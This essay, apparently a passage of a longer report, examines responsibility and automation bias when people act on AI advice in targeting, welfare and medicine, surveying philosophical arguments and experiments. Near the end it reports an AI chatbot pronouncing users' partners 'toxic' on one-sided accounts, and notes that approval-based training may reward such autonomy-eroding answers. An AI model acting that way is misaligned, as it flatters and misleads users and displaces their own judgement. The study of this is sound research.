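The last argument is that a person subject to a grave decision is owed a decision-maker who can understand what the decision means to them and answer for it, even if the AI's advice is good. Viveros Álvarez quotes the UN Secretary-General's warning against delegating life-and-death decisions to "the cold calculation of algorithms", and Pope Francis's view that human dignity depends on proper human control over the choices AI makes.

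The argument is strongest when the person affected can speak to whoever decides. Someone who missed three appointments at the benefits office can explain that a child was in hospital, and an official who has waited in a hospital knows what that is like. The ICRC's insistence on direct contact with detainees also has a practical benefit, because guards and officers learn things from conversation that aren't in any database. But officials also send form letters, and some decide hundreds of cases without meeting anyone. A claimant might prefer a quick automated decision with clear reasons and a right to appeal to a person over a human decision that takes five months.

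The argument is harder to apply to an air strike. The people under the bomb get no hearing whether or not the pilot's staff used AI, and an artillery crew firing at map coordinates has never known who was there. Critics can still ask that somebody consider these particular people before killing them. Human Rights Watch cites reports that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each person nominated by Lavender, often checking only that the target was male. In those cases, a person formally made the decision but gave it little consideration. The objection is to that kind of approval, and it would largely not apply to a commander who used the same list as a starting point for a real investigation.

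Adults may take advice about their own lives from any source they like. The argument that people are owed a human decision applies when a choice affects someone else. A friend waiting for an apology, or an employee about to lose a job, can reasonably expect the person responsible to have thought about them. Enforcing this by law between friends would be absurd, but the case for a legal duty is stronger for employers, because an employee has much more to lose and little power to object.

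### If the advice became more accurate than people

Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* contrasts the promise of greater accuracy with reports from Gaza that decision support can make unlawful harm worse. The advice may improve, though, which would make some of the objections much weaker.

The argument about excessive harm would still hold even if programs predicted deaths better. Investigators can count the dead after a strike and compare the number with the estimate, which helps developers improve the predictions, but no later event shows whether the deaths were excessive. A model might learn to match the verdicts of experienced commanders and lawyers, perhaps more closely than they match one another. That would show only that it agreed with them, and they could all be too permissive.

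Framing would matter much less if the AI's advice were better than the person's own judgment, since being drawn towards better advice usually helps. Woodcock and Dorsey reject the question of whether AI outperforms people, arguing that people and software produce outcomes together. This is a good reason to test the two together, but it is not a reason to exclude AI advice if the pair does better than the person alone. The remaining danger is accurate advice on the wrong question, such as how to strike a building that the commander should leave alone.

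Better AI advice would make people more likely to lose their own skills, because they would have less reason to practise. The loss would also matter less, because they would need those skills less often. An army has more reason to worry than a benefits office, because its enemy will try to make the software fail.

The claim to a human decision would remain just as strong, but honoring it could do serious harm. If commanders with AI advice killed fewer civilians by mistake than commanders without it, anyone who wanted to ban the advice would have to explain why more civilians should die for the sake of a more human process. In a welfare office, the harm might be some wrong refusals that an appeal could correct, and many claimants might accept that risk in order to talk to an official.

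## The case for holding organisations responsible, not the last human

Supporters and critics of AI advice both focus on the person who makes the decision. People who hold the third position point out that somebody else chose the software, decided how many people would check its output and set the pace of the work. Their argument draws on a philosophical dispute about whether anyone deserves blame when a machine makes a mistake.

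### Control and knowledge

People normally deserve blame for a harm only if they had some control over it and knew, or could have found out, what they were doing. A driver who cannot stop because the brakes failed without warning is not normally to blame, and neither is a nurse who unknowingly gives the wrong drug from a mislabelled bottle.

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), applied these conditions to machines. An ordinary product comes with instructions, written or understood, which pass control from the manufacturer to the user. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Occasionally nobody is responsible, as when a technician on Earth loses a Mars rover in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and society bears the loss. Matthias argued that machines that learn while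 in use would make such cases common. Their behaviour comes partly from experience that nobody programmed, so the manufacturer can't predict it and the operator can't control it. Blaming either would be unjust, yet Matthias thought society could not do without these machines, which leaves it with a responsibility gap.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to war and concluded that armies should not use such machines. Suppose an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have surrendered, without any fault in its orders or its aim. Its programmers are hard to blame, because they may have warned the buyers that this could happen, and a machine that really chooses its targets will sometimes choose ones they never intended. The officer who sent it is hard to blame too, because he or she did not control the choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow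 compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make real choices but are too young to bear full responsibility for them. He argues that somebody must be able to answer for every death in war, because the dead person's family is entitled to know who was responsible and why, and that it is therefore wrong to use a weapon when nobody can answer for the deaths it causes.

### When the software only advises

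Sparrow accepts that requiring human approval would solve the problem for a while. But he also describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons that mark each aircraft as friend or foe. If an icon is wrong and the pilot fires, the pilot controlled the weapon but did not know what the aircraft really was. With AI advice, then, the responsibility gap arises mainly when the person could not have known that the advice was wrong. Someone who approved a bad strike after 20 seconds with a single screen deserves much less blame than someone who had an hour and other evidence, who can fairly be held responsible.

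Matthias thought that a human check would rarely be available. One of his examples was a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, intended for places without a senior pathologist. He wrote that if every machine had an expert to control it, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". This was wrong, since hospitals and armies also use AI alongside their experts to save time. He also argued, more convincingly, that nobody can properly supervise a machine that has information they lack or works faster than they can follow.

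*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how responsible people feel when software narrows their choices. In the study, 274 people watched videos from a simulated delivery drone that ran into trouble ten times. Each time, they had up to seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI system left all six actions available or greyed out all but four, two or one. In the last round, every action led to a crash. People with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the other groups, although they had made the most accurate decisions in earlier rounds. Feelings of responsibility did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four or six actions.

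The group with one action most resembles an official who can only accept or reject a recommendation. The comparison is imperfect, because rejecting everything did nothing to save the drone, whereas rejecting a strike is a real alternative for a commander. The participants were also not trained operators, and feeling less responsible does not make someone less responsible. Still, an organisation that wants its staff to take approvals seriously has some reason to give them more than one workable option.

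*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that when someone adopts a recommendation without judgement, whoever is answerable for the recommendation becomes answerable for the decision. This rule is reasonable if it adds to the people who must answer, but not if it lets an official escape responsibility by not reading the file.

### Is there a gap at all?

Some philosophers deny that technology creates a responsibility gap. Tigard (2020) argues this in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, and so disagrees both with those who want a moratorium on AI and with those who want to bridge the gap. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks the difficulty is that too many people are responsible.

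Kiener is concerned with answering for a harm rather than with blame. In an example he takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver deserves no blame, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener argues that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did everything right. They may only need to explain what happened and give an assurance that they took care. After a fatal accident with a driverless vehicle, engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users may all have to answer for the death. It is less clear that each of them caused it in the way the lorry driver did, since a tester who missed a rare fault three years earlier is a much more distant cause.

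Other philosophers accept that gaps exist but are not alarmed by them. Simpson and Müller argued in 2016 that bridges sometimes collapse even though everybody took reasonable care, and that society can accept the same from AI if its makers reduce the risk as far as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that it is still disputed whether anyone can set such standards of care for AI, as they do for bridges. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, even welcomes some gaps. The idea is easiest to accept where every option is terrible. If a hospital has one bed and two dying patients, letting a machine choose might spare a doctor a heavy burden, but it might also let the managers who could have paid for a second bed escape responsibility.

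Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the term "responsibility gap" covers four different problems:

- Nobody deserves blame for a harm.
- People can't explain their own decisions to those affected, as when a doctor relies on a diagnosis from opaque software.
- A public agency can't account for its decisions to citizens, perhaps because a contractor keeps the workings of the software secret.
- The people who build or use a system don't see preventing harm as their job, or lack the ability or motivation to do it.

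A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for the others. For instance, compensation can help an injured patient without explaining the diagnosis. The last problem arises before any harm occurs, when an organisation can still address it.

### The operator as crumple zone

After an accident, the public usually blames someone, and Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that it is often the nearest operator. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person with limited control over a system absorbs the blame and so protects the system's reputation.

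One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water in a key tank, and a misleading indirect reading helped convince the operators that there was too much, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error, which was only part of the cause. Managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble from a clogged pipe, and they had told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners.

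The other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The stall warning then became misleading, because it stopped when the nose was so high that the computer treated the reading as invalid, and started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish traces this partly to certification rules, under which an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so only the pilot appears to have failed even if the handover itself causes the crash.

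These cases were selected, so they don't show how often operators are unfairly blamed. Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame fell on its manufacturer. The technicians couldn't have known about the fault, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had traced it to the software. Operators therefore seem most likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden and public and they could, at least in theory, have prevented it. People who approve AI recommendations will often be in that position, because their job is to stop errors.

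The same thing happens on a smaller scale in ordinary workplaces. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) describes workers who have to explain an AI system's decisions to customers. Other organisations expect their professionals to start from the AI's recommendation. If those professionals are later blamed for following it, they are being blamed for something their employer encouraged.

### Many hands

Large organisations had a similar difficulty long before AI, known as the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to single out anyone who deserves the blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that AI makes this worse in government, because data passes from one agency to the next and each may add a small error. A citizen with a wrong record may not know which office to ask.

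*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) defines a gap as a case in which no member of a group is "counterfactually" responsible, meaning roughly that none could have prevented the outcome alone. Suppose three officers decide on a strike by majority vote, and all three vote yes. If any one of them had voted no, the strike would still have gone ahead, so there is a gap. If each officer had a veto instead, any of them could have stopped the strike, so all three are responsible under this definition. The definition covers only part of what responsibility means, since most people would still blame an officer who voted yes without reading the file. But the example shows that whoever designs the approval procedure can create or remove a gap.

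### One wrong dose, six parties

In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses software to suggest doses of a blood thinner based on the patient's weight. An 80-year-old woman arrives one night with a blood clot. Her record gives her weight as 82 kilograms, but the entry is three years old and she now weighs 55. A junior doctor asks the software for a dose, and it suggests about one and a half times what the patient needs. A pharmacist approves the dose, and the patient suffers a serious bleed.

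| Party | What they knew | What they could have changed | What they can fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data owner: the regional records service | Many weights on file were old, but not that dosing software used them | Send the date with every weight | Supplying undated figures, especially if it should have asked about their use |
| Developer: the software company | The trials included only freshly weighed patients | Display the date, or refuse to suggest a dose from an old weight | The design, and any failure to warn buyers about the trials |
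| Purchaser: the hospital board | The manual described the trials, and night staff often skipped weighing | Test the software on the hospital's own records before using it | Using the software in conditions for which nobody had tested it |
| Manager: the head of pharmacy | Staff had twice reported old weights, and one pharmacist handled 40 requests an hour | Add a pharmacist, slow the queue or require a fresh weight | The workload, and ignoring the reports |
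| Operator: the pharmacist | The dose and the recorded weight, but not its age or what the woman looked like | Open the full record or call the ward, while the queue grew | Skipping a check there was time for, but not the length of the queue |
| User who asked: the junior doctor | The woman was small and frail, but the screen did not show which weight the software had used | Weigh her or question the dose | Failing to compare the advice with the patient |

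There is no gap here, because each of the six could have prevented the bleed. The people closest to the patient share some of the blame. The doctor had perhaps the best chance of noticing the mistake, and would bear more of the blame if the screen had shown "82 kg". The pharmacist would bear more if the queue had been empty, but with 40 requests an hour, there were only 90 seconds for each.

But the doctor and the pharmacist could have prevented only this bleed, while the developer, the board and the manager could have prevented many like it. Suppose the hospital handles 20,000 requests a year, one in 200 uses a badly outdated weight, and staff catch nine in ten of the resulting errors. About ten patients a year will still get the wrong dose. The board can know this in advance, even though no pharmacist can know which patients they will be. Matthias dismissed statistical knowledge as useless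 for settling responsibility because it can't guarantee that a machine will avoid an error. That is fair to a pharmacist looking at a single request, but a board needs statistical knowledge to decide whether to install the software and how many people should check it.

Much the same analysis applies to an air strike based on an outdated map. The defence ministry buys the software, and a commander decides how many targets the staff must process each day. But there may be nobody who, like the junior doctor, can see the people at risk. With a consumer chatbot, there can be only two parties instead of six. One company may choose the data, build the model and run the service, while the person asking about their painful calf is the user, the operator and the patient.

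### Duties for those who set the conditions

On this view, the main duties belong to whoever chooses the system, the staffing and the pace of work. They should test the system under the conditions in which people will use it, and set the workload according to how long a proper check takes. They should also act on reports of errors and, after a harm, explain their choices to those affected. Individuals are still responsible for carelessness in whatever these choices leave under their control. Command responsibility in war and product liability for defective goods are among the related legal doctrines, but the moral argument does not depend on them.

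The practical case rests largely on incentives. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can avoid blame have less reason to prevent harm. If the pharmacist always takes the blame, the hospital saves the salary of a second pharmacist and faces few consequences when a patient bleeds. Telling the pharmacist to concentrate harder will achieve little if the workload and the screen encourage quick approval. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) similarly argues that a system can change what operators focus on and how confident they feel, even though they remain responsible for the final decision.

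In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility for autonomous weapons, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance. This partly answers Sparrow's worry about punishing officers for things they could not control, because the person has volunteered. The volunteer would also have a strong reason to ask difficult questions before signing. But accepting responsibility does not make someone guilty of an error they could not have foreseen, and a general who signs for thousands of recommendations may know nothing about any of them.

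### The Flight 447 verdict

Two objections to this position are that it excuses individuals who should have done better, and that responsibility shared by many people becomes nobody's. The court case over Flight 447 provides some evidence on both.

In 2023 a French court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that the court found some errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link with the accident. Shared responsibility can disappear when organisations make mistakes but nobody can prove those mistakes caused the harm. But in May 2026 an appeals court convicted both companies and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). Prosecutors had focused on poor training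 and a failure to follow up earlier sensor faults.

So a court can hold organisations responsible even when pilots made the last mistakes. But the verdict came 17 years after the crash, and both companies said they would appeal. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) notes that the maximum fine of €225,000 amounts to a few minutes of either company's revenue. Such a small, late penalty is unlikely to change how a company trains its staff, though the damage to its reputation might.

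The word "solely" strengthens the objection about excusing individuals. France's accident investigators found that the crew had put the aircraft into a stall after mishandling the sensor problem. The companies could be mainly responsible for putting the pilots in that position even if the pilots made mistakes. Blaming one party more does not require blaming another less. For example, a manager who overloads a pharmacist does wrong, but the pharmacist should still read the screen.

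It is also unclear whether holding organisations responsible would make their staff less careful. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, people limited to two options felt about as responsible as people with six. But the researchers did not ask how responsible participants thought the operator's organisation was, or test what happens when people know that their employer will take the blame.

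Another weakness is that an organisation might avoid blame by not looking for faults. A hospital board that never tests its software can truthfully say that it did not know about the old weights. The organisation's duty therefore has to include looking for such faults. Shared responsibility can also end up being nobody's, so the organisation can record in advance who answers for the purchase, who sets the staffing and who deals with error reports. Those people need the authority and money to change things. If a hospital gives the job to a junior safety officer who can neither stop a purchase nor hire a pharmacist, that officer will be blamed for problems they had no power to fix.

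## Whether people with AI advice judge or defer

All three positions rest on a guess about what people do when AI advice is wrong. Supporters expect the user to catch the error, and critics expect the user to approve it. Those who would hold organisations responsible think the user's response depends mostly on workload and the design of the screen. Researchers have tested these guesses by giving deliberately wrong advice to officer cadets, doctors and thousands of members of the public, and counting how many followed it.

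### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. A guide showed how to tell them apart by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet did ten more rounds, with either ten or seven seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In the first five of these, a careful person could check the answer against the guide. In the last five, one of the three features was completely hidden.

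The cadet answered first, then usually received a recommendation and could change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing and training or was still in testing, and whether its recommendation was right or wrong. This produced eight conditions, and in a ninth the cadet received no advice and the first answer was final.

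For comparison, Kahn and colleagues used data from 702 civilians who had done the same task in an earlier nine-country survey. They chose people aged 25 or under who had attended university. The main results cover only the easier rounds in which the adviser was an AI.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
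| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after right advice, as a share of all these rounds ("algorithm aversion") | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The 3.9 and 8.3 percent figures both measure how often cadets gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. The lower figure is 20 such mistakes divided by all 516 rounds, including the roughly half in which the AI's advice was right and the mistake was impossible. The higher figure covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI, and trust in AI, so it is the better measure of how often wrong advice misleads a cadet.

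Even that figure probably understates the effect, because some people had chosen the wrong answer before the AI recommended it, so they could not switch to it. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right and civilians 52 percent. If their first answers in the easier rounds were about as accurate, cadets who began with a right answer gave it up after wrong advice roughly one time in nine, and civilians one time in three.

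Someone who guesses between two options will be right half the time, so the civilians' practice score means that many of them could barely do the task. A person who is guessing has good reason to take advice from a system that has supposedly been tested extensively, so taking it is not necessarily a sign of bias. But the gap between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores, so skill at the task does not seem to explain all of it.

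### Did both groups reject good advice?

Most of the people counted in the high figures for algorithm aversion did nothing wrong. Kahn and colleagues recorded aversion whenever the advice was right and the person did not switch answers. A cadet who had already answered correctly, and whose answer the AI then confirmed, would count as averse.

The description of the method suggests that the analysis covered only rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the totals don't fit this. Cadets received AI advice in 44 percent of their 2,360 rounds. The easier half of those comes to about 519 rounds, almost exactly the 516 in the analysis, so the count must include people who agreed with the AI from the start. Because the advice was right in only about half of the rounds, 44 percent of all rounds is nearly nine in ten of those with right advice. Most of these cadets had probably just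 identified the aircraft correctly.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were more likely to discount right advice than to accept wrong advice, and that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them less averse to AI advice. The count supports neither conclusion. They acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. A better measure would be the share of people with a wrong first answer who rejected the correct advice.

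### Why the cadets deferred less

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it had not. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference. The matched civilians responded to neither the testing nor the type of adviser. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is a good habit, but in this experiment the researchers decided at random whether the advice was right or wrong, so the well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other.

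Kahn and colleagues think military education, including the teaching on AI that all cadets receive, is a likely reason. The cadets knew more about AI and had more doubts about it. On balance, the civilians agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the cadets slightly disagreed. But neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who made the mistake once the analysis accounted for whether a person was a cadet or a civilian, so the experiment can't show why the cadets were more careful.

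The difference between the cadets and the civilians could have other explanations. The cadets' course director invited 529 of them, and 45 percent volunteered, for a small amount of course credit. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and ChatGPT became widely known in between. The cadets may have grown more cautious after seeing chatbots make confident mistakes during those three years, an experience the civilians did not have when they answered. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap in time matters little because the aircraft task is the same, but people's expectations of the adviser may have changed.

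The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because participants never got a second chance to answer in the rounds without advice.

### A little knowledge of AI

The civilians came from a much larger experiment, in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the aircraft task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023; journal version 2024). Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to overrate it, and people who knew a lot to treat it with care.

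The results roughly followed this curve. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, 25 percent among those in the middle, and 16 percent among those with the most. Background here combines how much people had heard about AI, whether they had used it or could program, and their score on two quiz questions. With familiarity alone, the chance rose more steeply, from 19 to 29 percent, then fell to 22 percent.

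These figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure willingness to defer, not how often deferring did harm. The top end of the curve is also based on few people. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on the index of AI background, while the highest score was 0.86, and only 25 people out of about 9,000 got both quiz questions fully right. The differences are a few percentage points, and Horowitz and Kahn did not train any of the participants, so the results do not establish that a short course on AI makes staff more gullible and a long one makes them careful.

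People also relied more on advice when they had reason to doubt themselves. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers in more than 25 percent of rounds with AI advice, compared with 18 percent for those who got every practice round right. When the adviser was described as extensively tested, people were most likely to follow a human analyst, but when it was described as still in testing, they preferred the AI. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may expect even an unfinished algorithm to make fewer mistakes than an untrained person.

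In both experiments the AI was wrong about half the time, far more often than any system an army would knowingly use. This matters because people may check a better system less, since a long run of correct results gives them little reason to check the next one. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

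More reliable software can still do less harm, even when its users catch fewer of its errors. Suppose one program is wrong 20 times in 100 and its user catches 15 of the errors, so five get through. A better program is wrong twice in 100 and its user catches neither error, so two get through. The better program does less damage, but its user is no longer a safeguard, and an organisation cannot rely on that user to catch a rare, disastrous error.

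### Soldiers who trusted the machine less

The largest military experiment found that personnel were reluctant to rely on AI advice, rather than too ready to defer to it, as critics fear. For *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, published online July 2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

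*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detailed information. Shereshevsky and his colleagues found no sign of automation bias, though he warns that this is a single study with clear limits.

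The comparison shows that soldiers did not defer to AI more than to people, but not whether they deferred too much to both. If a group approves 80 of 100 strikes when officers recommend them and 70 of the same strikes when software does, it is averse to the software, but perhaps it should have approved only 50. The effect of the extra information is also hard to judge. According to the abstract, explanations led to "more thoughtful evaluations". That would be good if the details helped soldiers spot weak cases, but details can also reassure people about a bad recommendation.

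The finding seems to conflict with early reports that Israeli officers approved Lavender's nominations in about 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues, citing the *Washington Post*, think those reports were probably wrong and that the way the military used Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. If so, an experiment on individuals may not detect the problem. An officer who follows an order to accept every nomination above a certain score is obeying a policy, whatever he or she thinks of the software. Kahn and colleagues argue that if senior leaders instruct staff, through written procedures, to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, those leaders are at fault.

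A smaller experiment in Australia, reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, found that AI advice made no detectable difference. In August and September 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers short films of a stranger approaching or passing friendly troops. The trainees controlled a gun with a computer mouse and had to decide whether to shoot. The stranger held either a rifle or a camera in some films, and either a gun or a phone in others. Some films had boxes and labels like those image-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong.

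Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on the decisions. In one set of films, participants were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger carried a camera rather than a rifle, so correct labels could have prevented some mistakes. The trainees seem to have relied on their own eyes. The researchers had told them the labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels altogether. With only 81 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but the Australian team had tested its trainees the year before.

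### Doctors with deliberately wrong advice

Doctors have done worse in comparable tests. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference sources. Half the doctors got unaltered recommendations, while the other half got recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

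Three assessors who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the proposed next steps. Doctors given unaltered advice averaged 84.9 percent, and those given the flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the loss fell entirely on the three altered cases, it was about 28 points per case. Looking at the AI's answer was optional, and about 70 percent of doctors in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors.

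The paper attributes the loss to automation bias, but the trial's design can't establish that. Every doctor had access to AI advice, so there is no score for doctors working alone. If doctors without AI would have scored 75 percent, then good advice raised their scores by about ten points and bad advice barely lowered them. If they would have scored 85 percent, then good advice added nothing and bad advice caused the whole loss. The results fit either possibility, though the first would be much less worrying.

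A Spanish simulation shows how much this baseline can matter. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but showed the doctor its suggestions in only some. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8 percent of cases where the doctor could see it and 38.8 percent of cases where the doctor could not.

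So doctors often made the same mistake as the AI without using it, probably because hard cases mislead both. Deference might therefore explain only the 17-point difference, not the full 55.8 percent. That difference was not statistically significant, and with so few doctors and cases, the study can't show whether deference had a large effect or none. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

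*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, says the clearest estimate of deference among doctors comes from an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82 percent to 46 percent.

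This study also had no unaided group, but that matters less here because experienced radiologists working alone would be unlikely to make the same mistakes as the wrong suggestions so often. More experienced readers did considerably better, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most senior were wrong more often than right. The initial run of correct suggestions may have made readers more likely to follow the wrong ones, which would fit Lyell and Coiera's finding on reliable automation.

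It seems possible to reduce doctors' deference. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors received advice from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors. Those who also saw warning cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not.

Real clinics may differ from all these tests. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some doctors received a chatbot's assessment of their patients. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish these doctors' notes from those of doctors without the chatbot, and it did little better than chance, which is some evidence that the doctors were not copying. However, the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly wrote what a doctor would have written anyway, and the researchers did not plant errors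 in the assessments to test whether doctors would copy them.

### Letting a chatbot decide

A doctor or soldier who defers has at least had training in the decision. Private users often ask a chatbot because they don't know what to do, and many of their questions have no right answer that an experimenter could compare with the advice. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, therefore looked for something else. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the team used an automated tool designed to protect privacy to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for three ways in which a conversation might weaken someone's control over their own life:

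- The user could come away with false beliefs about reality.
- The user hands a moral judgement to the AI, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- The user hands over a decision or action that depends on their own values.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations. Rates were considerably higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which made the other problems more likely.

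Some users had Claude write their romantic messages, including the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before replying. This went on for 50 to 100 exchanges or more. As far as the researchers could tell, these users sent the messages with few or no changes and came back for the next one. Others asked Claude's permission for everyday decisions and told it that it knew better than they did. In some conversations, Claude called a partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side of the story. A few users later regretted messages they had sent, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

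Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the person did next. They don't treat all deference as a problem. Someone who has no time to write to the council about a planned development loses nothing by asking an AI to draft the letter, if it says what they think. Deference becomes a problem if the letter argues for something they don't believe and they send it anyway.

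Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with a moderate or severe risk appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the models had changed, the users had changed, or different kinds of people had started giving ratings. Users also gave the conversations with these risks a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trains its models on user approval may therefore end up rewarding answers that encourage people to stop deciding for themselves. The higher ratings may also mean that some people like handing decisions over.

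### Soldiers and doctors compared

The soldiers in these studies resisted AI advice more than the doctors did, but their tasks were different. The cadets answered before they saw any advice, and could check it against three visible features. The Australian trainees could see the person on the screen. The doctors in Pakistan had to infer the correct diagnosis from written cases, and could read ChatGPT's reasoning before forming their own view. People probably defer less when they have already answered and can see the evidence. A radiologist who had to write down a rating before seeing the AI's might do as well as a cadet, and a targeting officer who reads a fluent summary of intercepted calls might do as badly as a radiologist. None of these studies gave both professions the same task. Horowitz and Kahn suggest running a military and a civilian scenario side by side, which would partly fill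 this gap.

Across the studies, training and experience reduced deference to wrong advice but didn't eliminate it. When the AI's advice was wrong, West Point cadets still made an avoidable error by following it about one time in twelve, and the doctors in Pakistan remained susceptible to wrong advice after 20 hours of instruction.

None of the military experiments put serving officers under operational pressure. The Israeli participants were military personnel, but they used a replica of a targeting system, without a night shift, a commander who wants 50 targets by morning, or the knowledge that a colleague may die if they delay. The registry entry for the trial in Pakistan, which MedPath reproduces, lists time pressure and fatigue among the things likely to make automation bias worse. Stress might instead make people fall back on their own senses, as the Australian trainees did, so it is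 uncertain whether pressure would make people defer more or less. The aircraft and labelling experiments also did not test the kind of advice that language models now give to military staffs, which is a paragraph of argument instead of a one-word verdict.

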